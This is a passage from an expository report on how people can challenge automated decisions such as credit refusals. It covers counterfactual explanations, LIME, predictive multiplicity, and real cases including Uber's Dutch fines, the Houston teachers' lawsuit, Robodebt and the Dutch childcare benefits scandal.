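Suppose a man who owes €2,000 applies to the same bank, but a clerk typed €12,000 into his file. As in the applicant's case, the agency's model turns a weighted sum, *z*, into a probability of repayment. Each €1,000 of debt lowers *z* by 0.07, and each €1,000 of yearly income raises it by 0.05. The data on file give him a *z* of 1.05 and a score of 0.74, so the bank refuses. With his real debt, *z* would have been 1.75 and his score 0.85.

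Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed the standard way to generate a counterfactual explanation. Call the man's recorded data *x*, the model *f* and the target score *y*′, here just above 0.80. A program looks for altered data, *x*′, that make this sum as small as possible:

λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

The first term grows as the altered data miss the target, and the second grows as they move away from the real file. The program raises λ until the score is close enough to the target. To measure the distance *d*, it divides the change in each feature *k* by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how much the feature typically varies among applicants, and adds up the results:

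*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ

Suppose the MAD is €10,000 for income and €3,000 for debt. The man would have passed with about €6,800 more income, a distance of 0.68, or with about €4,900 less debt, a distance of 1.63. If the other features would need larger changes still, the program picks income. The bank then tells him that he would have got the loan if he earned €6,800 more. This is true, and it may send him looking for a better-paid job when he should be looking at his file. (The advice might not even work as recourse. The method treats the features as independent, but a new job would also reset his years in his current job to zero.)

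The result depends heavily on how the program measures distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. They asked what changes would have given each student an average prediction. With an unscaled distance, one answer included a previous grade average of −1.6. With the formula above, the answers were sensible. One Black student would have needed a higher exam score and to be white, while none of the white students' answers involved race. This is evidence that the model used race. But a counterfactual that leaves race out doesn't show that race made no difference, because it describes only one of the ways the result could have changed.

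### Fitting a simple model nearby

Many explanations list the features that mattered most. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a widely used method for producing such lists, called LIME. It invents cases similar to the one in question, runs them all through the model, and fits a much simpler model to the results. In symbols, it chooses the simple model *g* that minimises

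Σ π(*u*) (*f*(*u*) − *g*(*u*))² + Ω(*g*)

where *u* stands for each invented case, π(*u*) is a weight that shrinks as *u* gets further from the real case, and Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity, such as a limit on the number of features. The weight is exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the distance from the real case and σ sets how wide the neighbourhood is.

To keep the arithmetic short, this example varies only the man's debt and sets σ to €4,000. The model gives him 0.77 with a debt of €10,000, 0.74 with the recorded €12,000, 0.71 with €14,000 and 0.59 with €22,000. The two cases €2,000 from the recorded debt each get a weight of 0.78, and the one €10,000 away gets 0.002. The best-fitting line falls by about 0.013 for every extra €1,000 of debt. A full explanation would include a similar slope for each of the main features.

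LIME can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a program that classified online messages as being about Christianity or atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the program relied partly on the word "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. A developer who learns this should stop trusting the program, even though most of its answers were right.

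LIME can also give different explanations for the same person's file on two runs, because it generates its cases at random. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, gave LIME the lowest mark for stability, 1 out of 5, along with DiCE, a popular program for generating counterfactuals. The marks are the researchers' own judgements after reading the literature. LIME's explanation can also change with the width of the neighbourhood. Wachter and colleagues fitted lines around the same point on a wavy curve with a single input. The lines sloped up or down depending on how much of the curve they covered, so the "explanation" of that feature's effect could reverse.

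### What would the right decision have been?

To say that a refusal was wrong, the man needs a standard to compare it with. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König define the following:

- **The normatively correct decision** depends on what the bank wants to know but can't observe. It is *d*\* = *y*, where *y* is 1 if the person would repay and 0 if not.
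- **The epistemically correct decision** depends on *p*(*x*), the true probability that someone with the person's real features *x* would repay. The bank should approve if *p*(*x*) is above its threshold τ and refuse otherwise.
- **The actual decision** depends on the model's estimate *p̂* and on the recorded data *x̃*. The bank approves if *p̂*(*x̃*) is above τ.

The bank refused the man because the model's estimate of his probability of repaying, *p̂*(*x̃*), was 0.74. If the model is accurate for people like him, the actual probability, *p*(*x*), is 0.85 and the epistemically correct decision was to approve. Of 100 such people, about 15 would still default. Lending to them would be epistemically correct but normatively wrong, and nobody can identify them beforehand.

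"Correct" here means correct by the bank's own aims. These definitions don't cover a borrower's complaint that a threshold of 0.80 is too strict, or that the bank's data reflect past discrimination. But the borrower only has to show that the bank failed to follow its own rule, without having to win an argument about ethics. This is useful because people settle most of these disputes by negotiation, outside court.

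### An error somewhere nearby

An explanation can suggest an error by conflicting with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on a public set of 1,000 German credit records and looked at the applicants it rejected. One had asked for 1,344. If he had asked for 1,382, the model would have accepted him. Asking for 38 more shouldn't turn a bad risk into a good one. (The researchers had let this model overfit. It was right 68% of the time, while approving everybody would have been right about 70% of the time.)

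The two applications are so similar that they presumably deserve the same answer, so one of the answers is wrong, but it could be the acceptance. Freiesleben and colleagues prove this with a counterexample, slightly adapted here. Suppose applicants differ only in one feature, *x*, which ranges from 0 to 1 and equals their true probability of repayment. The bank approves anyone whose estimated probability is above 0.5. Its poor model estimates the probability as 2*x* when *x* is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2*x* otherwise.

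An applicant with an *x* of 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40, and the bank refuses her. Her counterfactual explanation is that she would have got the loan with an *x* of 0.26, which gives an estimate of 0.52. She can fairly complain that the bank treats almost identical people differently. But the true probabilities are 0.20 and 0.26, so the bank should have refused both, and the error she has found is that it approves applicants with an *x* of 0.26.

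LIME has the same limitation. Around an *x* of 0.6, this model's estimate falls as *x* rises, although the true value rises. LIME would accurately report that the estimate falls, and someone who knew the subject would see that the model was faulty. But the bank correctly approves everyone near 0.6.

These examples show that such explanations can't justify overturning a decision, but they can still justify reviewing it, which Huang and Grote think requires only a serious possibility of error. An applicant who learned about the 38 would surely have met that standard, and a loan officer who saw it ought to reopen the file.

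People often lack the evidence to show that a decision was wrong. According to *Beyond Explanation* (2026), lack of access to evidence was the main obstacle in 126 of 168 court cases about algorithmic decisions (75%), while opacity accounted for only 7%. The sample leaves out people who understood so little about a decision that they never sued, so it probably understates how much opacity matters.

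### Wrong data

The man with the mistyped debt has the simplest case. He shows the bank a statement for €2,000, the bank reruns the model, and his score rises from 0.74 to 0.85. His argument assumes that the model is right, which the bank can hardly deny while using it to refuse people. He also has to show that the correction changes the outcome. If he really owed €8,000, the corrected score would be 0.79 and the refusal would stand.

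To show that incorrect data led to a wrong decision, a person needs to know what is on file and what the model would have done with the right figures. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to be able to see the data held about them and run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs.

Wachter and colleagues thought counterfactuals would help people find errors in their data. An organisation may hold tens of thousands of items about someone, and a counterfactual can show which are worth checking. Huang and Grote are less optimistic, and give the example of Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records show that her debts are too high relative to her income. If the bank told her the highest ratio it would have accepted, she could calculate that hers was already lower and realise there was a mistake. But errors in data are mostly random, so nothing ensures that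 she will get that counterfactual. The bank could more easily ask her to confirm what it has on file.

That is clearly the better method for a model with four features, and it would have caught the mistyped debt in a minute. It is less convincing for a model with thousands of features. It also doesn't guarantee that the bank will find every error, as Huang and Grote claim. They mention that the bank might have used the wrong formula for the ratio. Aisha wouldn't notice that error if the bank showed her only her income and debts, because both were correct.

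### When equally good models disagree

A woman who changed jobs four months ago might have a file with no errors and get 0.77 from the agency's model. With slightly different choices, such as another random starting point for training, the developers could have produced a model that was just as accurate overall but gave her 0.83. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity, and they call the collection of equally good models a Rashomon set, after the Japanese film whose witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

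Suppose the agency trains 100 such models, and 60 would refuse her while 40 would approve her. If she should get the loan, 60 models are wrong about her, and if she shouldn't, 40 are. Either way, a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong. In general, the chance is at least the smaller of the two shares. Freiesleben and colleagues count this as evidence that can justify reversing a refusal, unless the bank has good reason to think its own model is better than the rest.

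That conclusion is too strong, because the 40% applies to a random draw from the 100 models and doesn't show which side is right. The bank's model may be one of 60 that judged her correctly. As *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) explains, disagreement between models concerns whether a prediction could have been different, not whether it is correct. Agreement doesn't prove that a prediction is correct either. If all 100 models received the file with the stranger's missed payments, they might all wrongly refuse the applicant because of those payments.

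The spread of the scores also matters. If all 100 scores fall between 0.78 and 0.82, the woman is a borderline case under every model, and any threshold will produce some borderline cases. If the scores range from 0.55 to 0.92, the data provide little information about people like her, and the bank has a good reason to look for other evidence.

One response is to give her the benefit of the doubt. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), which studies predictions of reoffending, suggests that an institution could resolve ambiguity in the person's favour if the institution's existing principles support doing so. Criminal justice has such a principle, but lending generally doesn't, and adopting one would cost lenders money. Suppose 78 of every 100 applicants in her position would repay, and the bank earns one unit on each repaid loan and loses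 four on each default. If it lent to all 100, it would earn 78 units and lose 88.

Developers can also try to reduce the disagreement. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes ways to correct models where they conflict, using data kept back from training to check that each correction improves the predictions. This helps only if those data include enough people who have recently changed jobs.

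The proposal in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) seems the most sensible for the bank. It would tell deployers how much the predictions of equally accurate models differ for each person. The loan officer could then ask this woman for her employment contract instead of relying on the 0.77, though the officer might not do so. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) points out that earlier research generally hasn't tested whether differences between models still affect the outcome when a human makes the decision.

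The reliability of such a measure depends on which models are compared. An agency that wanted its decisions to look reliable could train 100 near-copies of the same model. Freiesleben and colleagues would require a random sample of plausible, high-performing models, drawn without looking at the person's file. Even a sample drawn this way might show little disagreement. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* notes that many distinct models can still make mostly the same predictions.

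### Facts the model never had

A refusal can also be correct given the features in the model but wrong once the bank considers another fact. Suppose 1,000 people correctly receive a score of 0.76, and 760 of them would repay. The model doesn't consider savings, but 200 of these people have enough to cover a year of instalments, and 184 of them (92%) would repay. Of the other 800, 576 (72%) would repay. If one of these 200 people shows the bank her savings, the bank has a reason to raise her probability of repayment from 0.76 to 0.92, and by its own rule it should lend to her.

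Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence. They base it on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's 1947 principle that beliefs should rest on all the available evidence. They also offer a proof that if a model makes the best possible use of its features, giving it more features won't increase its errors on average. For a simple count of errors, this holds when the threshold is 0.5. At 0.80, it holds if each wrongly approved loan counts as much as four wrongly refused ones, which is how this bank already weighs its losses.

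The bank seldom has a figure like the 92%. If it had data on how savings affect repayment, it would probably have put savings in the model. The applicant therefore has to persuade an officer that her savings matter enough, and two officers could reasonably disagree. People will also volunteer only the facts that help them. If everyone with savings learns to mention them, the applicants who don't will be those with no savings, and the officer should trust their scores a little less.

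Still, this may be the only kind of evidence a person has if their data are correct and their score is the same under every model. Freiesleben and colleagues consider it particularly important when a model predicts poorly, because that often means relevant facts are missing.

### Letting people question the model

Huang and Grote doubt that an organisation can choose the right counterfactual for someone who wants to challenge it, because there are usually many true ones. They return to Kyle Behm, whom several employers rejected after a personality test. It may be true that he would have got an interview with a better test result, and equally true that he would have got one with more work experience. Only the former would have helped him complain of discrimination, and an employer that gets to choose has every reason to send him the latter. (Organisations can also produce explanations that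 are deliberately misleading, which someone who sees only the letter can't detect.)

Sending all the relevant counterfactuals isn't practical. A rejected candidate might have got an interview if she had been a white man, even though changing only her race or only her sex wouldn't have been enough. To rule out discrimination, the employer would have to test every combination of changes to protected characteristics. With one alternative for each characteristic, there are 7 combinations for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

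People also need knowledge to interpret counterfactuals. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the explanation is that his risk wouldn't be high if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets are often low in iron, so the pattern is reasonable in general. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that in his case leaves him with too much iron. He can challenge the prediction only if he receives this particular explanation and knows enough medicine to see why it doesn't apply to him.

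Huang and Grote propose letting people query the model several times with inputs they choose. The man with the mistyped debt could start by entering his true details, which would give a score of 0.85. Since the bank had used 0.74, he would know that something in his file was wrong before he saw it. The woman with the new job could enter five years in the job instead of four months. If her score rose to 0.90, she would know that her short time there had counted against her, but not whether it should have.

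The number of questions has to be limited, since someone with unlimited access could reconstruct the model or work out private facts about the people whose data trained it, so it is important to ask the right ones. Huang and Grote compare an affected person to a patient with a headache, who knows her own life better than anyone but can't say which part of it is causing the pain. They would therefore provide case workers who know the model, the law and earlier cases, much like the free advisers Vredenburgh suggested.

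People could use the same access to game the model. A borrower who learned that €4,900 less debt would be enough could have a relative pay it off for a month. Huang and Grote add that already privileged people are better placed to do this. The risk is smaller when someone challenges a decision than when she seeks recourse, because in a challenge she must prove that her facts were true when the bank decided. Savings are easier to fake than a correction to the record, since she could borrow the money for a day. The bank could guard against this by asking for six months of statements.

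Cost is a stronger objection. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that training extra models, letting people query them and responding to everyone's additional evidence would be expensive and could expose company secrets. They reply that if an organisation can't support people who want to challenge its decisions, perhaps it shouldn't automate those decisions. That answer is harsh on small lenders, and it treats quite different expenses alike. Showing people their files costs little. Training 100 versions of a small credit model is a one-off expense, which the agency could spread over every applicant it scores. Reading bank statements and employment contracts takes an employee's time in every case, so lenders are most likely to object to that.

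### Reasons instead of weights

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that banks should give borrowers a justification instead of a technical explanation. The argument relies on an old distinction in the philosophy of science between how somebody arrives at a conclusion and how they defend it afterwards. People expect a judge to support her verdict with the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, not to describe which neurons fired as she reached it. On this view, a list of feature weights is closer to a description of neurons than to a justification.

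Górski also compares a credit score to the evidence of an expert witness. A Polish court nearly always accepts such evidence, but it can't justify a judgment by saying only that the expert had decided. Similarly, a bank should have to justify a refusal by saying more than that the score was too low. It should set out the facts and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and explain how they lead to the refusal. Górski thinks EU consumer credit law already requires this if courts read its right to an explanation broadly.

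Some of the evidence that technical explanations confuse people comes from Górski's own earlier studies, in which lawyers saw the output of methods such as LIME and weren't sure how to interpret it. Lawyers aren't typical borrowers, but borrowers are unlikely to find the output easier to understand.

For the man with the mistyped debt, a technical explanation might state that debt contributed −0.84 to *z*. A justification might state that the bank lends only to people with a probability of repayment above 0.80, and that he falls below this threshold because he owes €12,000 and has too little income for that debt. Both contain the error, but only the justification includes the debt figure, which he can recognize as wrong and dispute. A justification would also show the woman with savings that the bank hadn't considered them. It would help the woman with the new job less, since the bank could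 write an equally reasonable letter whichever of the 100 models it used.

A justification can also be persuasive without giving the real reason for a decision. Górski suggests that large language models could write letters justifying credit decisions, using the case file and the output of technical methods. Because language models can state false things convincingly, logical rules would keep the letters accurate. But the rules would have to check each letter against what the credit model did, and for that the bank needs the technical explanation that Górski would keep from borrowers. Otherwise a letter could give an applicant's debts as the reason when the model had marked her down for her postcode, and she would spend her appeal arguing about the debts.

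## What happens when people challenge a decision?

Suppose the applicant has seen her file and knows that the missed payments aren't hers. She can ask the agency or the bank to look again, complain to a supervisory authority, go to court, or join others with the same complaint. Most people try the cheap routes first. The routes also differ in how much she has to prove and how much she has to know before she starts.

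### Asking the organisation to look again

If a woman's credit file lists two payments that someone else with her name missed, she needs to know who holds the incorrect record and what is wrong with it before an internal review can help her. In the United States, she can dispute the payments with the credit agency, which must delete an entry that is wrong or that it can't verify. But the agency usually asks the lender that reported the payments to check its own records, and these will show that somebody with her name missed two of them. She has a better chance if she can point out that the account has a different date of birth.

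EU law also puts most of the burden on the organisation, which must be able to show that its data are accurate. But in a 2025 case about a refugee's recorded gender, the Court of Justice held that people who want a correction may have to supply whatever evidence they can reasonably be expected to have. Neither rule helps the woman whose savings the model never considered, because her file contains no mistake.

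Some of the best figures on how often people ask for a review come from Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. Many treatments need the insurer's approval in advance. KFF, a US health policy research group, found that insurers ruled on nearly 53 million requests in 2024 and refused 4.1 million wholly or in part. Patients and their doctors appealed about 11.5% of the refusals, and about 81% of those appeals, or roughly 380,000, succeeded at least partly. They did not appeal the other 3.6 million or so refusals.

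Not all of these refusals involved AI, and the published figures don't separate the ones that did. They also don't show that 81% of all refusals were wrong, because people tend to appeal when they have a strong case, and doctors often send records that were missing the first time. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general reported that 13% of a sample of refused requests from one week in June 2019 had met Medicare's coverage rules. If that rate held for all 3.6 million refusals, they would include about 470,000 treatments that insurers should have approved, more than the appeals restored.

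Families who sued the insurer UnitedHealth in 2023 allege that nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long someone will need care after a hospital stay, is wrong over 90% of the time. They base that figure on the share of appeals that succeed. But they also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. The results from such a small, self-selected group can't show how often the tool is wrong for everyone else. UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides coverage. In February 2025 a federal judge let part of the case go ahead.

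Appeals succeed less often on the federal marketplace for individual health insurance, where KFF found that people appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims in 2023 and insurers upheld 56% of the refusals they reviewed. A bank could copy Medicare Advantage's rule that an insurer that stands by its refusal must send the case to an independent reviewer, without waiting for the patient to ask.

### Complaining to an authority

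A complaint to a data protection authority is free, and the complainant doesn't have to prove that anyone broke the law. She describes what happened, and the authority can demand documents she couldn't get. The organisation then has to show that it complied. But people complain only if they suspect a breach. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) cites a survey in which nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions.

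The drivers whose case led to the Uber fine had help. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case covers incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems automatically blocked drivers' accounts temporarily if they detected signs of possible fraud or if customers' ratings were too low, and permanently if the ratings stayed low. Blocked drivers earned nothing through Uber. The signs of fraud included detours that might have inflated the fare and trips that a driver seemed to have accepted without intending to complete.

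A Swiss digital-rights group, PersonalData.io, helped French Uber drivers seek data about the algorithmic decisions that affected their work. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, then complained on behalf of 171 drivers to the CNIL, the French data protection authority. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) dates the complaint to 2020, with additions in 2021. The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, took over the case because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. It began investigating in April 2021, according to Taylor Wessing's *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million*.

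The Dutch authority dealt with the complaint in parts, fining Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in July 2024 for transferring their data to the United States. In August 2026 it added €824.99 million for the automated decisions and for telling drivers too little about them. It found that no human was involved in the decisions, which made this a simpler case under Article 22 than the loan officer's. The announcements don't specify whether the fraud detection used machine learning, but that doesn't affect whether Article 22 applies.

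Uber disputes both the facts and the amount. In the Reuters report *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling quotes a spokesperson who called the fine disproportionate and said that Uber's policies include human review and a chance to dispute suspensions. Uber said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. (Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, reported Uber as saying only that it *no longer* did so.) Uber also said that only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021.

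The count of 126 people covers one year and one ground for deactivation, and leaves out everyone Uber suspended over suspected fraud. Dividing the fine among those 126 gives about €6.5 million each, which sounds excessive, but the authority calculated the fine from Uber's turnover. The fine is about 1.85% of the company's worldwide turnover in 2025, and the legal maximum is 4%.

Uber has appealed, and as of October 2026 no court had given a final decision. It is also contesting the two earlier fines. Courts often reduce or annul large fines on appeal. A May 2026 analysis reported by PPC Land found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR had been annulled or was being challenged.

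Uber has stopped the conduct, so the complaint may have protected other drivers. But no one has recovered lost income through it, because the fine doesn't go to the drivers. Six years after the complaint, PersonalData.io is preparing a class action seeking compensation for them.

### Going to court

In court, the person who brings the case usually has the burden of proof. To get compensation under the GDPR, the applicant has to prove that the agency or the bank broke the rules, that she suffered harm, and that the breach caused the harm. If she proves all three, the organisation must then prove that it wasn't responsible. She would need the bank's threshold, or someone's sworn account of it, to show that she would have got the loan with a clean file. Lack of access to evidence was the main obstacle in most of the court cases described earlier.

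Judges can make decisions easier to challenge by requiring the better-informed side to explain itself. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by several British and Portuguese drivers whom Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed their cases. The court held that Uber hadn't shown this review to be much more than symbolic, and ordered it to give the drivers information about the decisions. If other courts follow that reasoning, the bank will have to prove that the officer read before signing, and the loan applicant won't have to prove otherwise.

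For decades, EU discrimination law has let workers challenge their pay without knowing how it was set. In the *Danfoss* case of 1989, women at a Danish manufacturer earned less than men on average and couldn't tell how the company set individual pay. The Court of Justice held that when a pay system is completely opaque, a gap in average pay is enough to make the employer prove that it isn't discriminating. The women still needed those averages, though, and a rejected job applicant seldom has comparable figures. In 2012 the court held that such an applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired somebody else or why, although a refusal to disclose any information can count against the employer.

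The European Commission's 2022 draft directive on AI liability would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a fault had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. A new product liability directive has comparable rules for products sold from 9 December 2026. But it covers only injuries, damaged property and lost data, so it won't help someone who was refused a loan.

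### The Houston teachers

Teachers in Houston, Texas, won their challenge without proving that any score was wrong. From 2011 the school district had judged its teachers using the Educational Value-Added Assessment System, from the software company SAS. The system predicted each pupil's test result from earlier results and attributed any difference to the teacher. It was a large statistical model estimated from years of test data, somewhere between a simple rule and what people now call machine learning. The district aimed to have 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective leave.

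SAS treated its equations and code as trade secrets. Teachers could see their scores, but neither they nor the district could recalculate them, and the district didn't check them. The district admitted that it wouldn't promptly correct a mistake in one teacher's score. A correction would have meant rerunning the whole analysis, at considerable expense, and might have changed every other teacher's score.

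Several teachers and their union sued, and the federal court in Houston gave its main ruling in May 2017. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith rejected their argument that the scores were too unreliable for any rational employer to use. But the US Constitution requires a public employer to follow a fair procedure before taking away someone's protected job. He held that a jury could find this procedure unfair because the teachers had no meaningful way to check the scores that might get them fired. He didn't order SAS to reveal its secrets. He reasoned that if a public body can't provide a fair procedure while using a secret algorithm, it should stop using the algorithm for that purpose.

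The district settled the case in October 2017, before it reached a jury. It agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that the teachers couldn't verify, and paid $237,000 towards the union's legal fees.

This was a clever way around the problem of evidence, because the teachers challenged the secrecy itself, which had been their main obstacle. Their expert only had to testify that nobody could check the scores without the equations and code, and the district didn't rebut that. Someone whose benefits were cut by a state agency could make the same argument, but the loan applicant couldn't, because this part of the Constitution restrains public bodies and her bank is private.

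### Robodebt and acting together

Robodebt used simple arithmetic, with no machine learning. It averaged yearly income over every fortnight, but recipients often couldn't tell that the department had done this. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in 2017 that the early letters were unclear and had left out the helpline number.

The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. A government normally has to show that somebody owes a debt, but recipients had to disprove theirs, sometimes with payslips that were years old. People who had thrown the payslips away, or whose employer had closed, had little evidence to offer.

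Some of them won anyway. The Royal Commission into the scheme, which reported in July 2023, described how members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal decided from 2017 onwards that averages alone couldn't establish a debt. The department accepted each decision for the person concerned but continued the scheme. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level, and by not appealing, the department avoided a published ruling from a higher one. Later recipients therefore had no way to know that others had won with the same argument. Officials knew more than recipients did, because lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law. The Royal Commission found that officials later misled the Ombudsman.

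Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, then looked for a case that would produce a public ruling. In the first case, the department recalculated the woman's debt as zero after she sued, which left the court little to decide. In the second, brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded, and in November 2019 the Federal Court declared by consent that the demand was invalid because average income wasn't evidence that she owed anything. This ruling could apply to everyone whose debt was based on averaging, and the government abandoned the method.

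By then other recipients had started a class action, in which one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The lead claimants have to prove what the organisation did to the whole group, while most members need to know only that they belong to it. Justice Bernard Murphy approved a settlement in June 2021 and recorded that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The government had agreed to refund the money it collected and pay a further A$112 million.

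At first, compensation looked limited because the claimants had little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission found such evidence, and the claimants reopened the case. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to the court's approval.

Europe has comparable collective routes. The GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to complain or sue for them, as the French drivers did, and member states may let such organisations act without any individual's authorisation. Someone still has to notice that the cases are alike. In Australia, noticing this took a legal aid service with many clients, a campaign that collected their stories, and considerable luck in which debts the department chose to defend.

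### When the courts side with the agency

Parents in the Netherlands had a harder time, because for years the highest administrative court, the Council of State, agreed with the tax authority. The authority paid childcare benefit in advance and later required parents to prove that they had paid their own share of the costs. Suppose a family's childcare cost €10,000 a year, of which the benefit covered €8,000. If the parents could prove payment of only €1,500 of the remaining €2,000, the authority could reclaim the whole €8,000. The court upheld this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019.

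The authority did use machine learning in this affair. From 2013, a risk-classification model that learned from past cases picked out applications for officials to check. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model's use of whether an applicant had Dutch nationality was discriminatory. Parents didn't know that a model had selected them, and Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials who checked the applications couldn't see why it had. Replacing the model wouldn't have ended the scandal, because human fraud investigators also treated every customer of certain childminding agencies as a suspect, and the all-or-nothing rule made the demands ruinous.

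Pressure from outside the courts eventually worked. A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, noticed that many parents who used the same childminding agency had lost their benefits at the same time. The National Ombudsman investigated, and in 2017 told the tax authority to compensate them. Journalists and a few members of parliament kept asking for documents. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee concluded in its report *Unprecedented Injustice* that the authority, legislators and the courts had all failed the parents. The government resigned a month later.

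In 2017, Sandra Palmen, then a lawyer at the tax authority and now the minister responsible for redress, advised that the authority had treated this group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors didn't follow the advice.

That work continues. A ministerial letter in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government's official publications site, reports that the redress agency had assessed all of the more than 69,000 applications by the end of 2025. Parents it recognised as victims got at least €30,000, and €40,400 on average. In answers to the Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house of parliament, the government put the total at over €1.7 billion, which at that average implies roughly 42,000 recognised parents.

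The government set the €30,000 minimum so that victims wouldn't have to prove everything again, but this led it to compensate parents who weren't victims. According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), seven insiders had told the newspaper NRC that the ministry wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, which would be nearly half of all those recognised. The ministry isn't reclaiming the money. Some generosity was reasonable after the authority had disbelieved nearly everyone for years, but NRC also found that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings and that the extra cases delayed help for the real victims.

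Parents with larger losses can claim further compensation. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that the foundation handling most of these claims closes about 300 a month and would have to close at least 675 to meet the government's target for the end of 2027. The government's online procedure is faster and can produce an offer within a month, but four in five parents choose the foundation, where they can tell their story. The authorities also took some of the affected families' children into care, and EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that a promised review of those files isn't going ahead for now.

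### Do better explanations lead to fewer appeals?

People in these cases challenged decisions that nobody had properly explained to them. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin tested how explanations affect people's desire to challenge a decision. They asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read about how the AI worked, another read about how it had reached its recommendation in their case, and a third got no explanation.

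*People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a ResponseSource press release from November 2026, reports that confidence in the reliability of the process rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, on a seven-point scale. The intention to appeal, also measured on a seven-point scale, fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who read how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who read about their own case. Most of the gain in trust was connected with feeling respected. Henning and Langenbach, in *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap*, also found that giving reasons makes public decisions seem fairer.

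It may be good if explanations lead to fewer appeals. People accept losing more easily when the court has explained its decision, and those who appeal only because they are baffled or insulted spend money and months on cases they will probably lose. Feeling respected also matters in itself, regardless of its effect on the number of appeals.

But the participants couldn't tell whether the imagined ruling was right, so the experiment couldn't show whether the explanations deterred people who should have appealed. A general explanation of how an AI system works contains nothing about errors in a particular case, yet it lowered the intention to appeal almost as much as an explanation of the participant's own case did. This suggests that people responded more to receiving an explanation than to its content. An organisation could use this to reduce appeals, as the submissions on contestability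 quoted at the start warned.

The experiment also measured people's intentions to challenge a decision, and far fewer may act on them. Even among people given an explanation, the average intention was above the midpoint of the scale. In Medicare Advantage, where the stakes are real, people appeal about one refusal in nine.

A fall in appeals can be good or bad, depending on who still appeals. Suppose a bank refuses 100 people, 20 of them wrongly. Without explanations, 50 people appeal, including 10 of those wrongly refused. When the bank starts sending explanations, appeals fall to 40. If the explanations help people recognise errors, those 40 might include 18 of the 20 wrongly refused, and a competent reviewer would reverse 45% of the appealed decisions instead of 20%. If the explanations only soothe people, the 40 might include just 8 of the wrongly refused, so the reversal rate would stay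 at 20% and two more wrong refusals would stand. A bank that reports a drop in appeals should therefore also report how many succeeded before and after the change.

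## What must the organisations behind a decision show one another?

When an applicant challenges a bank's refusal to lend to her, the bank may be unable to explain it fully, even if it wants to answer honestly. The credit agency knows that two missed payments lowered her score and which lender reported them, but it sends the bank only the score, 0.76. The loan officer may therefore have nothing to tell her beyond that score and the bank's threshold.

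### What the credit agency tells the bank

From December 2027, the EU AI Act will require the agency to write two sets of documents for different readers. The first, required by Article 11, is technical documentation on how the agency designed, trained and tested its system. Bagave and colleagues summarise its purpose as demonstrating compliance and letting the authorities check that compliance. The bank has no general right to read this documentation, but it does get the second set, the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13*, a page with the Act's current text, lists what the instructions must contain.

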